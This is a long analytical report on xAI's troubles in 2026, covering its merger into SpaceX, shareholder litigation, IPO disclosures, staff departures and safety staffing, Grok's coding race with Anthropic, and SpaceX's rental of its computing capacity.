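Tesla's deal also had some protection that the merger lacked. *Tesla's $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Tesla cited a review under its policy on related-party transactions, the deals a company makes with its own insiders. More persuasively, outsiders bought into the same round. Storyboard18 lists Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco among the investors, who put in $20 billion altogether. If they paid the same price as Tesla, that is decent evidence that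 it was a market price, although Nvidia also sells chips to xAI and so had its own reasons to invest.

Tesla's shareholders had never approved these terms. In November 2025 they voted on a nonbinding proposal about investing in xAI. Storyboard18 reports that they opposed the idea, while Electrek's May article says they approved a $2 billion investment. Either way, they voted two months before Tesla agreed to the deal.

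The merger had fewer safeguards because both companies were private. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the legal liability of directors and officers, cites the columnist Matt Levine, who said that if two public companies controlled by Musk merged, independent directors would ordinarily review the deal, outside advisers would judge whether the price was fair, and shareholders would vote. Levine added that someone would probably sue.

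*Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI hired different law firms. That gave investors little protection if both clients answered to Musk. Sullivan & Cromwell, which advised xAI, was also defending Tesla against shareholders suing over xAI.

The price put on xAI determined how much of the combined company SpaceX's existing shareholders kept. At $250 billion for xAI and $1 trillion for SpaceX, xAI's owners received a fifth of it. If xAI was worth only $125 billion, their fair share was about 11%, and SpaceX's shareholders gave away roughly $100 billion. Musk would have gained only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX. Otherwise, he lost at least as much on his SpaceX stake as he gained on his xAI stake.

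Tesla's and SpaceX's shareholders had opposing interests in the merger, though Electrek treats them as victims of the same scheme. Tesla was on the selling side by then, so a generous price for xAI would have helped Tesla and hurt SpaceX's older investors.

### Would a court care about the post?

Directors and officers owe their company a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in its interest and not use it to enrich themselves. A deal between two companies with the same chief executive does not automatically breach that duty. Delaware has long been the usual legal home of large American companies, and in the leading cases its courts have asked whether the controlling person dealt fairly and whether the price was fair.

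Musk has already won a similar case. In 2016 Tesla paid $2.6 billion for SolarCity, a struggling solar panel company where Musk was chairman and the largest shareholder. Tesla shareholders sought up to $13 billion, calling the purchase a rescue of his own investment. Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules for Elon Musk in $13 Billion Lawsuit Over Tesla-SolarCity Deal* (2022) reports that a Delaware judge found he had not unjustly enriched himself. According to Teslarati, the state's Supreme Court found errors in parts of the judge's analysis but upheld the ruling because Tesla had paid a fair price. A judge could therefore accept that xAI was in bad shape in January 2026 and still find that Tesla paid a fair price.

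Shareholders who sue now would probably face less favorable law than the SolarCity shareholders did. Tesla and SpaceX are now Texas corporations, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) notes that Texas lets companies restrict the type of suit shareholders usually bring over such deals. The D&O Diary argues that sending key approvals through Nevada companies can also reduce a controlling shareholder's risk, because a plaintiff there must allege knowing misconduct as well as unfair dealing.

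Investors can also complain that someone hid a material fact from them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, given everything else already known. If Musk had decided by January that xAI needed rebuilding "from the foundations up", that was very likely material to anyone buying shares at a $230 billion valuation. But it would be difficult to prove that he had decided this by then.

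Musk's post is good evidence of what he thought on 12 March, but much weaker evidence of what he thought in January. Between the merger and the post, five more co-founders left and the audit probably began, and either could have changed his mind. He wrote that the company had been wrong from the start, which implies that the faults existed when Tesla and SpaceX agreed to pay, but he could have concealed them only if he knew about them.

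Critics would do better to cite evidence from the time of the deals, such as Tony Wu's January email about losing Claude and The Information's report that Musk was unhappy with Grok. Both suggest that Musk knew about weaknesses in xAI's products. But to show that he thought the whole company needed rebuilding, a plaintiff would probably need his messages or board papers.

On 12 March, when Musk plainly believed that xAI was badly built, Tesla completed its investment. Critics could fairly ask why Tesla's board went ahead, an argument Electrek did not make in March. Most likely the January contract obliged it to once regulators had approved the deal; EVMagz (2026) reports that their approval was a condition. By then Tesla was also getting shares in SpaceX as a whole, which depended much less on Grok.

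### How much investors already knew

Musk's defenders can point out that xAI's troubles were public well before his post, but those who invested earlier had less warning. Four co-founders had already left when SpaceX bought xAI, and two more resigned a week later. Two days after the purchase, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt, scant revenue and well-funded rivals. Fortune warned on 11 February that the departures could "spook potential investors" in a SpaceX listing.

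Anyone buying SpaceX shares in June could have read all of this. Tesla's and SpaceX's shareholders could not have read most of it before their companies agreed to the deals, though they would have known that xAI was losing a lot of money. The two boards had less excuse, because they could have asked xAI for its accounts, its test results and a list of who had left.

It is also possible that buyers wanted something other than Grok. The Next Web counts the Colossus computer and the audience on X among xAI's assets, and xAI kept both when the researchers left. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk did not mention Grok when he announced the merger. He wrote about putting AI in space, free of the limits on building it on Earth.

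Equipment and X can explain only part of the $250 billion SpaceX paid for xAI. According to The Verge Today (2026), about $20 billion of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 went to xAI. The article misleadingly describes this as SpaceX directing money to xAI, but SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, and its prospectus restates earlier years as if it had. X was worth $44 billion when xAI bought it, according to Electrek. Together, that year's equipment and X come to $64 billion, about a quarter of the price. Equipment bought earlier would raise the share somewhat, but most of the price must have been for AI products that xAI had yet to build, and the departures and the rebuild put those products in doubt.

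### The suits by Tesla's shareholders

Several reports connected the post with an existing lawsuit by Tesla shareholders, but they disagreed about what the suit concerned. Electrek reported that it was about the founding of xAI. The Next Web wrote that it was about the $2 billion investment, and that Musk's admission gave the suit "additional force".

Electrek is right. *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery opinion that dismissed the litigation, describes three suits from May and June 2024, about 19 months before Tesla agreed to invest. All three are derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

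Michael Perry's suit, the first, accuses Musk of selling Tesla shares on inside information. The Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island makes a similar claim and also alleges that he took a business opportunity belonging to Tesla when he founded xAI, and that he hired Tesla's employees for xAI and Twitter. The third suit, from the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders, focuses most on xAI. It alleges that Musk also diverted microchips from Tesla and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes the plaintiffs calling it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and move talent and resources to it.

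These complaints all predate the March post, so none of them quotes it. Perry filed the most recent version of his in June 2025. No suit over the investment itself seems to have become public.

The Next Web's claim that the post strengthened the litigation is doubtful too. Whether Musk should have offered xAI to Tesla in 2023 doesn't depend on how well he built it. If anything, the post could reduce the damages, since Tesla lost less by missing out on a badly built company than on a good one. The post wouldn't affect the claims about staff, chips and data.

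On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits without deciding whether Musk had done anything wrong. In June 2024, within hours of the Cleveland fund's filing, Tesla's shareholders had voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas and to require that derivative suits go to Texas courts. The plaintiffs argued that the old rule should apply because it was in force when they sued. David answered that Tesla had announced the new rule before any of them sued.

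*Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move* (Price, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May. No decision seems to have been publicly reported since. If they lose, they can still bring the case in Texas.

### What SpaceX told buyers in June

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, Axios reports. Both figures include xAI. SpaceX also listed Musk's political statements, the media attention he attracts and his other ventures among the risks to shareholders, according to Phillips. In an earlier draft, the company warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported in April.

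SpaceX's IPO filing was much vaguer about the staff. In a passage about the difficulty of integrating acquired businesses, SpaceX told buyers that its AI work involved continuing "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings". SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds connected with trade unions, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on 16 June. It said the filing did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had written that xAI was being rebuilt. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes the letter.

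SOC is right that seven of the eleven left in those two months. But it owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised investors to be wary of them. It wrote four days after the listing, too late to help the first buyers. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company.

SOC also objected that SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for impairment, a large and unexpected fall in value that a company has to record in its accounts. This is probably SOC's weakest objection. When one company buys another under the same control, American accounting rules generally require it to keep the assets' old book values instead of recording the price it paid. SpaceX accounted for xAI this way, so it probably never recorded most of the $250 billion and had no need to write it down. Older assets, such as those from Musk's purchase of Twitter, could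 still have needed a test.

The omission of the departures is more serious. American law can make a company liable for a prospectus that omits a material fact, even if nobody meant to deceive, so investors who bought in June would not have to prove what Musk believed in January. Every co-founder except Musk had left a business that made up a fifth of the merged company's value. Few people would call that trivial, and "changes in personnel" does not convey it. SpaceX could have settled the matter by adding two sentences to the prospectus. Its best defense is that Musk had announced the rebuild on X and newspapers had covered the exits for months, so the prospectus was unlikely to have misled many buyers.

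Buyers may struggle to bring such a claim anyway. In *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to SpaceX's mandatory arbitration, which sends shareholders' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She asked the SEC to delay the listing because of this and other concerns about SpaceX's valuation and governance. SpaceX listed three days after her letter, and Musk kept about 82% of the votes.

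## Who joined and who left after the apology?

Nobody seems to have reported a hire from the candidate review. The people known to have joined xAI after Musk's apology came mostly from competitors or from SpaceX. Departures, which SpaceX described to investors as "changes in personnel", continued. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left by mid-May, and xAI laid off about 60 more people in November. SpaceX had renamed xAI to SpaceXAI by May, and the group was called SpaceX Super Intelligence by November.

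### What came of the candidate review

Musk does not appear to have said how many people he and Akis contacted. No one seems to have published the name of a person hired through the review, or an account from a candidate who heard back. Business Insider's April article *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* repeats Musk's announcement about past candidates but gives no results.

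This silence is only weak evidence that the review failed. Someone who got a job this way might not want colleagues to know that xAI had once turned them down. But Musk likes to welcome recruits on X, and hiring an outstanding engineer whom xAI had wrongly rejected would have proved his point, so he would probably have mentioned such a hire by December.

The best-known recruits of March 2026 did not come from the review. Jason Ginsberg had announced his move from Cursor before Musk apologised. Devendra Singh Chaplot, a senior researcher, announced his own move on 14 March, a day or two after the apology. xAI could hardly have found him in its old files, interviewed him and agreed terms in that time.

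The timing is less decisive for a recruit known only as "Benji", whom Musk welcomed to xAI and X on 25 March. xAI aimed to complete its main interviews within a week for some jobs, so a candidate contacted after the apology could have joined by then. Basenor's *xAI Adds New Team Member as Musk's AI Venture Expands* (2026) mentions the candidate review and describes the welcome as part of the same pattern. But Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop, offers no evidence that Benji had previously applied to xAI and acknowledges that his role was not public.

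By April xAI had also cut several members of its recruiting team, according to people who spoke to Business Insider. Akis's Talent Engineering was a separate group, so the cuts may not have affected the review. In May xAI was advertising for technical recruiters again, which suggests that it was replacing recruiters.

### Recruits from other AI companies

Ginsberg and Andrew Milich came from Cursor, which investors had valued at $29.3 billion in November 2025. Fortune considered them key hires because the market for coding tools was growing fast. A month later, xAI put them in charge of its product team, which covered Grok's main chatbot, its voice product and Imagine, its image and video generator. xAI assigned another industry recruit, Beibin Li, to refine Grok's coding model. Milich and Ginsberg may well have worked on coding too, but their new responsibilities were much broader than the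 work that had made Cursor successful.

Many of their former colleagues followed them in August, when SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. On the day of the announcement, Musk called into a video meeting of Cursor's staff. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The purchase almost certainly brought Musk more AI engineers than all the publicly named individual hires combined.

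Chaplot had been a founding member of Thinking Machines Lab, the company started by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. FinTech Weekly's *xAI's Superintelligence Push Just Got a Co-Founder of Mistral AI* also describes him as a robotics researcher and a co-founder of Mistral, a French AI developer. He was to work directly with Musk on training Grok, and by April he led pretraining.

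Manuel Kroiss had previously done the work Chaplot took on. It isn't clear whether Kroiss gave notice before or after Chaplot announced his arrival in March. Chaplot may have filled the gap Kroiss left, or Kroiss may have left because Musk had brought in someone else to do his work.

Milich, Ginsberg and Chaplot all held senior jobs at xAI in April. Whether all three were still there in December is unclear.

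### The last co-founders

Ross Nordeen's exit on 27 March differed from most of the others because he had been a close aide to Musk. The Next Web cites a description of him as Musk's "right-hand operator", and Business Insider says he was formerly one of Musk's closest deputies. Musk might expect to lose researchers to a competitor, but he had less reason to expect such a close aide to leave. Neither outlet gave a reason for Nordeen's departure or Kroiss's.

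The Next Web argued that xAI's problems must be organisational, because every co-founder left despite the company's $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. But the valuation also made the co-founders rich enough to leave. The article also argued that no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture once its creators have gone. That is too strong as a general rule, and Chaplot's arrival shows that xAI could still attract an experienced researcher. But what happened to his team over the next two months is decent evidence for the article's pessimism about xAI.

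### More than 50 departures by May

The Information reported in May that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok's models had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February. The total excludes the co-founders and includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, although Briefs' summary of the report, *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026), describes those who left as walking out.

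The total also doesn't measure the effect of the rebuild, because it includes people who left in February and early March, before Musk announced that xAI was starting again. Some of them are probably among the dozen or so senior engineers whose exits Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in March.

At least 11 of those who left went to Meta and another seven to Thinking Machines Lab, according to Briefs. Together they make up roughly a third of the departures. Competitors evidently wanted their skills, even if xAI dismissed some of them for poor work. xAI hired Chaplot from Thinking Machines Lab in the same period.

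Pretraining suffered most. Briefs reported that the team had shrunk to a handful of people by May, from about 15 when xAI built Grok 3. A very small team can train a large model, but each person has to know much more of the system, and a new leader like Chaplot, who had been in the job for about two months, has fewer people to learn it from.

Directly comparing three famous recruits with 50 departures would be unfair, because reporters name senior hires but give a total for departures. Dozens of ordinary engineers could have joined xAI without press coverage. The company had more than a thousand employees, and the number it hired in those months isn't public. The state of the pretraining team is better evidence of trouble than the total number of departures, because it would also reflect new hires.

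Senior staff outside research also left. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left in April, according to a chart of the company's executives in The Information. He was the second finance chief to leave in less than a year.

### The November layoffs

In November, xAI laid off most of its Imagine team, around 60 people, within about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. This was the largest single cut that reporters have described since Musk's apology. xAI had already cut part of the team earlier in the year.

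In February Musk had listed image and video generation among the areas where xAI was in first place. At the time, Guodong Zhang ran Imagine, xAI's image and video product. After he left, xAI put Xuhui Jia, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu in charge of training the models, and Milich and Ginsberg in charge of the product. Within about seven months, most of the team had gone. xAI may have wanted to spend the money on coding, where it was behind, but such a deep cut to a product Musk had recently praised also fits the employees' complaint about constant changes of direction.

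### Managers from SpaceX

In April Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive in charge of its Starlink satellite internet service, became president of xAI. In a memo seen by Business Insider, he told staff that the company was "clearly behind" and announced new heads for most of its work, effective immediately. The table compares these appointments with those Musk made two months earlier.

| Work | In charge from February | In charge from April | Background of the April appointees |
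|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Kroiss | Devendra Chaplot | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Grok's chatbot and voice product | Aman Madaan | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor |
| Coding model | Kroiss | Beibin Li (later stages of training) | Microsoft and Meta |
| Image and video models | Zhang | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Google DeepMind (Jia) |
| Computing infrastructure | – | Daniel Dueri | SpaceX |
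| Data | – | Matt Monson | SpaceX (Starlink) |

Of the four people Musk had chosen in February to lead xAI's main areas, only Madaan still had a senior job. He now ran the tools and data systems that xAI uses to build its models.

Nicolls divided the work fairly sensibly. He gave the models and products mostly to people from AI companies, and the computers and data to engineers from SpaceX. This partly answers the worry about the March audit, that managers from a rocket company can't easily judge AI research. But Nicolls, who chose the researchers, came from the satellite business himself.

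In the memo he also called the computers' performance in training "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months. He presumably meant that xAI's chips were doing much less useful work than they could. Running Colossus efficiently is an engineering problem, so this weakens the view that large-scale engineering was xAI's strength and research its weakness. SpaceX's engineers also had a better chance of fixing this problem than a shortage of research ideas.

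Engineers from Tesla and SpaceX had also been helping at xAI's Palo Alto office. After the co-founders left, Musk at times had dozens of direct reports. DeKraker had complained of too many middle managers, but by the spring xAI may have had too few. Nobody can supervise dozens of people closely while also running Tesla and SpaceX, so appointing a president was probably overdue.

More SpaceX managers followed. On 8 June xAI told staff that Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had been at SpaceX since 2021, would replace Diego Pasini as head of its human data team. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes Pasini as a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. The human data team has hundreds of experts who teach Grok about subjects from finance to science. Chaplot's pretraining team does different work, so Garabedian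 did not take over all of Grok's training, although the headline could suggest that he did.

Lazarus (2026) reports in *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts* that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, also formally helps oversee xAI's operations and is responsible for a full-time workforce of 22,000. With that workload, she probably leaves most daily decisions to Nicolls.

xAI remained unsettled at first under its new managers. *Chaos at xAI... Just as Elon Musk Needs Investors to Believe* (Elmarhar, 2026) summarises a July Bloomberg report that described changes of leadership and shifting priorities. Teams reportedly measured Grok against each major update from Anthropic, and some internal chat channels were named after Claude. Elmarhar refers to an "identity crisis", though the phrase may be his own rather than Bloomberg's. His account is second-hand, but its claim that Musk relied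 on Starlink executives matches the appointments of Nicolls, Monson and Garabedian.

Copying the leader is a reasonable way to catch up, and it gave xAI's teams a clear target, but it can also keep them working on whatever Anthropic released last. One of the former employees who spoke to Field in February had already complained that xAI would not try anything new.

### Who was responsible for safety?

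Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until he resigned in February. He is best known for Adam, a method for adjusting a model efficiently during training. The 2014 paper he co-wrote about it has more than 95,000 citations, according to The Next Web.

xAI's former safety team had also left by February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. By his account, Musk responded that such teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

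Musk is partly right, because a safety team that can't delay a release may do little except make the company look responsible. But making everyone responsible for safety doesn't solve this, because an engineer working long hours to catch up with Claude has little time to look for dangerous behaviour and a strong incentive not to delay a launch. Musk's answer would be more convincing if he had described how an engineer at xAI could stop a release. Mowshowitz noted that Musk did not address claims that staff pushed everything straight to users.

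Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Musk, but former xAI employees made similar complaints. One who left early in 2026 told Field that many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety and its focus on sexual content made with Grok.

It is unclear who took over Ba's safety work or how many people did it after the rebuild began. Business Insider names no head of safety in its account of the April memo, though xAI may have had one. Aditya Gupta probably took on some of the work, because Nicolls put him in charge of post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model to human preferences and usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. Testing whether a finished model is safe to release is a separate task, ideally done by people who didn't train it.

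Musk did not list safety among the aims of the rebuild in his two March posts. The public parts of Nicolls's memo are about catching up with competitors and making better use of xAI's computers. SpaceX's warning to investors about the sexually abusive images shows that the company had commercial reasons to care about safety.

In June a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he repeatedly warned about Grok's safety, discriminatory bias and other risks, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs a think tank on AI safety. His claims are unproven, but if they are true, xAI fired at least one engineer for treating safety as his job, which Musk said everyone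 at the company should do.

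## Did the rebuilt company catch up with its rivals?

xAI had not caught up by early December 2026, and the best evidence comes from Musk. Grok missed his mid-year target for coding, and in November he conceded that its next version was weaker than a model Anthropic was already selling. SpaceX's AI business nevertheless took in nine times as much money in the third quarter as in the first, mostly by renting computers to companies xAI was trying to beat.

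### The coding target

At the Abundance Summit in March, Musk set a goal of catching up in coding by the middle of the year. xAI released Grok 4.3 in April, but its real attempt to meet that goal was Grok 4.5, which it introduced jointly with Cursor in July. Martin Peers of The Information reported that Musk promoted it as "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but much faster.

If he was right, Grok had improved a great deal. Vals AI had put an older version about 20 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench. Speed matters too, because a programmer may prefer a slightly weaker agent that finishes in half the time. But he was selling Grok, and he had compared it with a model that was fairly easy to match. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, from a more powerful class of models, on 9 June. Peers judged that SpaceX was "late to the party", though he also took the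 release as a sign that the company was doing more than renting out computers.

A month later, in his video meeting with Cursor's staff, Musk was still talking about catching up. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises The Information's account of the meeting, which came from five anonymous insiders. Musk contrasted xAI with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called "dominant" in their markets, and praised Anthropic. He also said AI models were sure to become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build the technology before other companies did. On its own, the speech would be weak evidence about Grok, because an employer welcoming new staff has a reason to stress how badly he needs them.

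On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. This remark is stronger evidence because he was criticizing a product he was about to sell. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

That forecast points to January or February 2027, after the end-of-year deadline Musk set in his March reply to Peter Wildeford. Nine months earlier, in February 2026, he had also expected Grok's coding model to be state of the art in two to three months.

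Even if Grok 5 arrives on time, passing Opus 5.5 would not make it the best model on sale, because Anthropic released a more capable one, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before Musk spoke. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding, so Musk's choice of comparison was fair for everyday programming.

Grok also had few users compared with the largest chatbots. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) cites figures from the research firm SimilarWeb showing that Grok received 3% of visits to chatbot websites, compared with 65% for ChatGPT and 22% for Google's Gemini. But web traffic is a poor guide to success in coding. Anthropic and all the other companies shared the remaining 10%, yet Anthropic was selling so much that it had run short of computers.

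### What SpaceX got for $60 billion

In April, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the company. In June it said it would buy Cursor, and it completed the $60 billion purchase around 15 August.

Investors had valued Cursor at less than half that price nine months earlier, but its sales had grown quickly. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimates that annualized sales rose from $100 million at the end of 2024 to about $4 billion in May 2026. SpaceX therefore paid around 15 times annual sales. Sacra puts xAI's sales at $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, so SpaceX had bought a coding business with slightly higher sales than all of xAI.

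The purchase gave SpaceX a leading coding product that many programmers already paid for, which xAI had never managed to build. It did not directly improve Grok. Programmers write code in a tool like Cursor, which sends difficult requests to a language model that can come from another company. Many of Cursor's customers used it with Claude, as xAI's own developers had until January.

Cursor could still help improve Grok over time. A coding tool can record what programmers ask for, which suggestions they accept and what they rewrite by hand, and such records are excellent for training a coding model. They would also be a less awkward source of training data than the Claude answers that xAI had reportedly been using. How much of this data SpaceX can use depends on what Cursor's customers have agreed to share. The two companies worked together on the launch of Grok 4.5 before the sale closed,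 so Grok may already have had some of the benefit.

SpaceX also wanted Cursor's employees. According to Pearl, 45 of them had left since April, although the company was hiring quickly and had grown overall. It is hard to tell whether this was ordinary turnover or the start of losses like xAI's without knowing who the 45 were.

By early December SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). The change makes sense if SpaceX wants programmers to associate the tool with its own model. But Cursor had succeeded as a place to use whichever model worked best. If SpaceX pushes customers towards Grok before it is the best choice, some will probably go to Claude Code or Codex.

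### Why SpaceX rented out its computers

Musk's companies built the first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. But xAI used less than half of its capacity in 2025, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times. Several executives suggested renting out the unused capacity. Musk refused until April 2026, when Anthropic approached him.

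In May SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes Colossus 1 as more than 220,000 Nvidia chips drawing over 300 megawatts. A few weeks later Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. Together the two contracts were worth about $26 billion a year, which Fortune (2026) noted was more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

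Musk denied that the spare capacity came from weak demand for Grok. He said in May that Colossus 2, the newer and larger site, would be used only for Grok and SpaceX's other AI products. But SpaceX later rented part of it to Reflection AI, a start-up that develops its own models. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* values the deal at $6.3 billion. Musk may have meant what he said in May and changed his mind because of the price.

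The price helps explain why the chips were rented to Google instead of being used for Grok. Google pays roughly $8,400 a month for each of the 110,000 chips, or about $11 billion a year. To match that, Grok would have had to earn around three times what Sacra estimates all of xAI was taking in.

This comparison puts Grok at a disadvantage, because chips used to train a model earn nothing until people pay to use the finished product. A company that counts only what each chip earns today will always prefer renting out its chips to using them for research. Musk seems to have moved partly toward this approach. Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, reports that Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered most, not its benchmark scores.

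By renting out computing power, SpaceX also helped Anthropic, xAI's strongest competitor in coding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of "difficulties with compute", and the company had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude, the product that Grok was supposed to overtake. Anthropic loosened those limits as soon as it announced the deal, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026).

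### How much of the money came from Grok

SpaceX reports its AI revenue in a segment that also includes advertising on X and, since August, Cursor. It now calls the segment Super Intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, traces the term to President Trump's order that AI be called "super intelligence".

The segment took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter, including $1.6 billion from the new rental agreements, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nearly all the rent must have come from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that a single buyer, which SpaceX identified only as "Customer B", provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. That comes to about $1.5 billion.

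Everything else in the segment, including Grok and X, therefore brought in about $960 million. The whole segment had brought in $818 million in the first quarter, before the rental deals. So the business that existed when Musk announced the rebuild had grown by about 17% in three months. That is healthy growth, but much slower than that of Claude Code, whose sales had more than doubled in the first six weeks of the year.

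The AI segment's revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter to $7.56 billion, out of $14.6 billion for all of SpaceX (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). SpaceX split the segment's revenue into only two parts, $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines rent, Grok and Cursor (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

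Rent can still be roughly estimated. SpaceX owned Cursor for about six and a half weeks of the quarter, and at $4 billion a year Cursor would bring in around $500 million in that time. If X's advertising revenue was about the same in the second quarter as in the third, Grok and the segment's smaller products were making a little over $400 million a quarter. If they made the same in the third quarter, about $6 billion is left for rent.

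| Quarter of 2026 | AI segment's revenue | Rent from new agreements | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $818 million | None | $818 million |
| Second | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion | About $960 million |
| Third | $7.56 billion | Probably about $6 billion | Probably about $1.5 billion |

The estimate could easily be wrong by a billion dollars, since SpaceX said more people were also adopting Grok. But even if Grok and Cursor each made twice as much as assumed here, rent would still be more than two-thirds of the segment's revenue. Anthropic's original contract alone was worth $3.75 billion a quarter, and the two companies enlarged it between May and October.

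Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Faisal both overstated the rent, writing that it provided more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That can't be right for the third quarter, when all of "solutions and infrastructure" came to only 48%. The mistake seems to stem from an accurate claim in The New York Times. According to IT之家, the newspaper attributed more than half of SpaceX's revenue to the AI division, whose share was 52%.

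The rent probably made the AI segment profitable as well. The segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $1.26 billion in the second. In the third, SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from the segment that includes Starlink. That leaves about $420 million for the AI and rocket businesses combined. Since the rockets had lost roughly $600 million in the second quarter, the AI segment most likely made a profit in the third.

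Operating profit leaves out most of the cost of new data centres because companies spread that cost over several years. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on buildings and equipment for AI in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue.

### The renamed group chat

The New York Times reported on 23 November that Musk had renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and several outlets repeated the story in late November. According to IT之家, the newspaper had seen internal messages and spoken to three people familiar with the matter. The chat had hundreds of members, all engineers in the AI division.

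Later versions left out that Musk used the name only briefly and that he did so in August, the month he spoke to Cursor's staff. The headline of Udinmwen's article presents the phrase as a warning from Musk about where the money was, which makes it sound like a new policy. SpaceX had already been renting out computers for three months by then, so Musk was more likely trying to shame the engineers than announcing a plan.

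His other messages support that reading. He posted figures in the chat showing that xAI trailed its competitors, and he made some engineers justify their chip use there every week. He warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their job, and he called such waste a betrayal of the team. He would have had little reason to write this if he had given up on Grok. But people who fear being fired for a failed experiment will try fewer risky ones, and xAI probably needs some risky experiments to pass Anthropic.

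Musk also closed or shrank several projects that competed with coding work for staff and chips. In September SpaceX ended his animated AI companions, one of which would undress on request. In the autumn it moved resources away from Digital Optimus, the AI agent for office work that Tesla had been developing when xAI paused Macrohard. The Digital Optimus team, which had begun by teaching an AI to play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*, did not meet Musk's expectations. Its Tesla engineers went to work on Grok's main model and coding.

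These cuts are the clearest sign that the rebuild now had a priority. They also mean that the project Musk had expected in February to become xAI's most important had stalled twice in nine months, with a different design each time. At a staff meeting in November, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, repeatedly told employees that they were behind Anthropic.

### Is xAI a failure?

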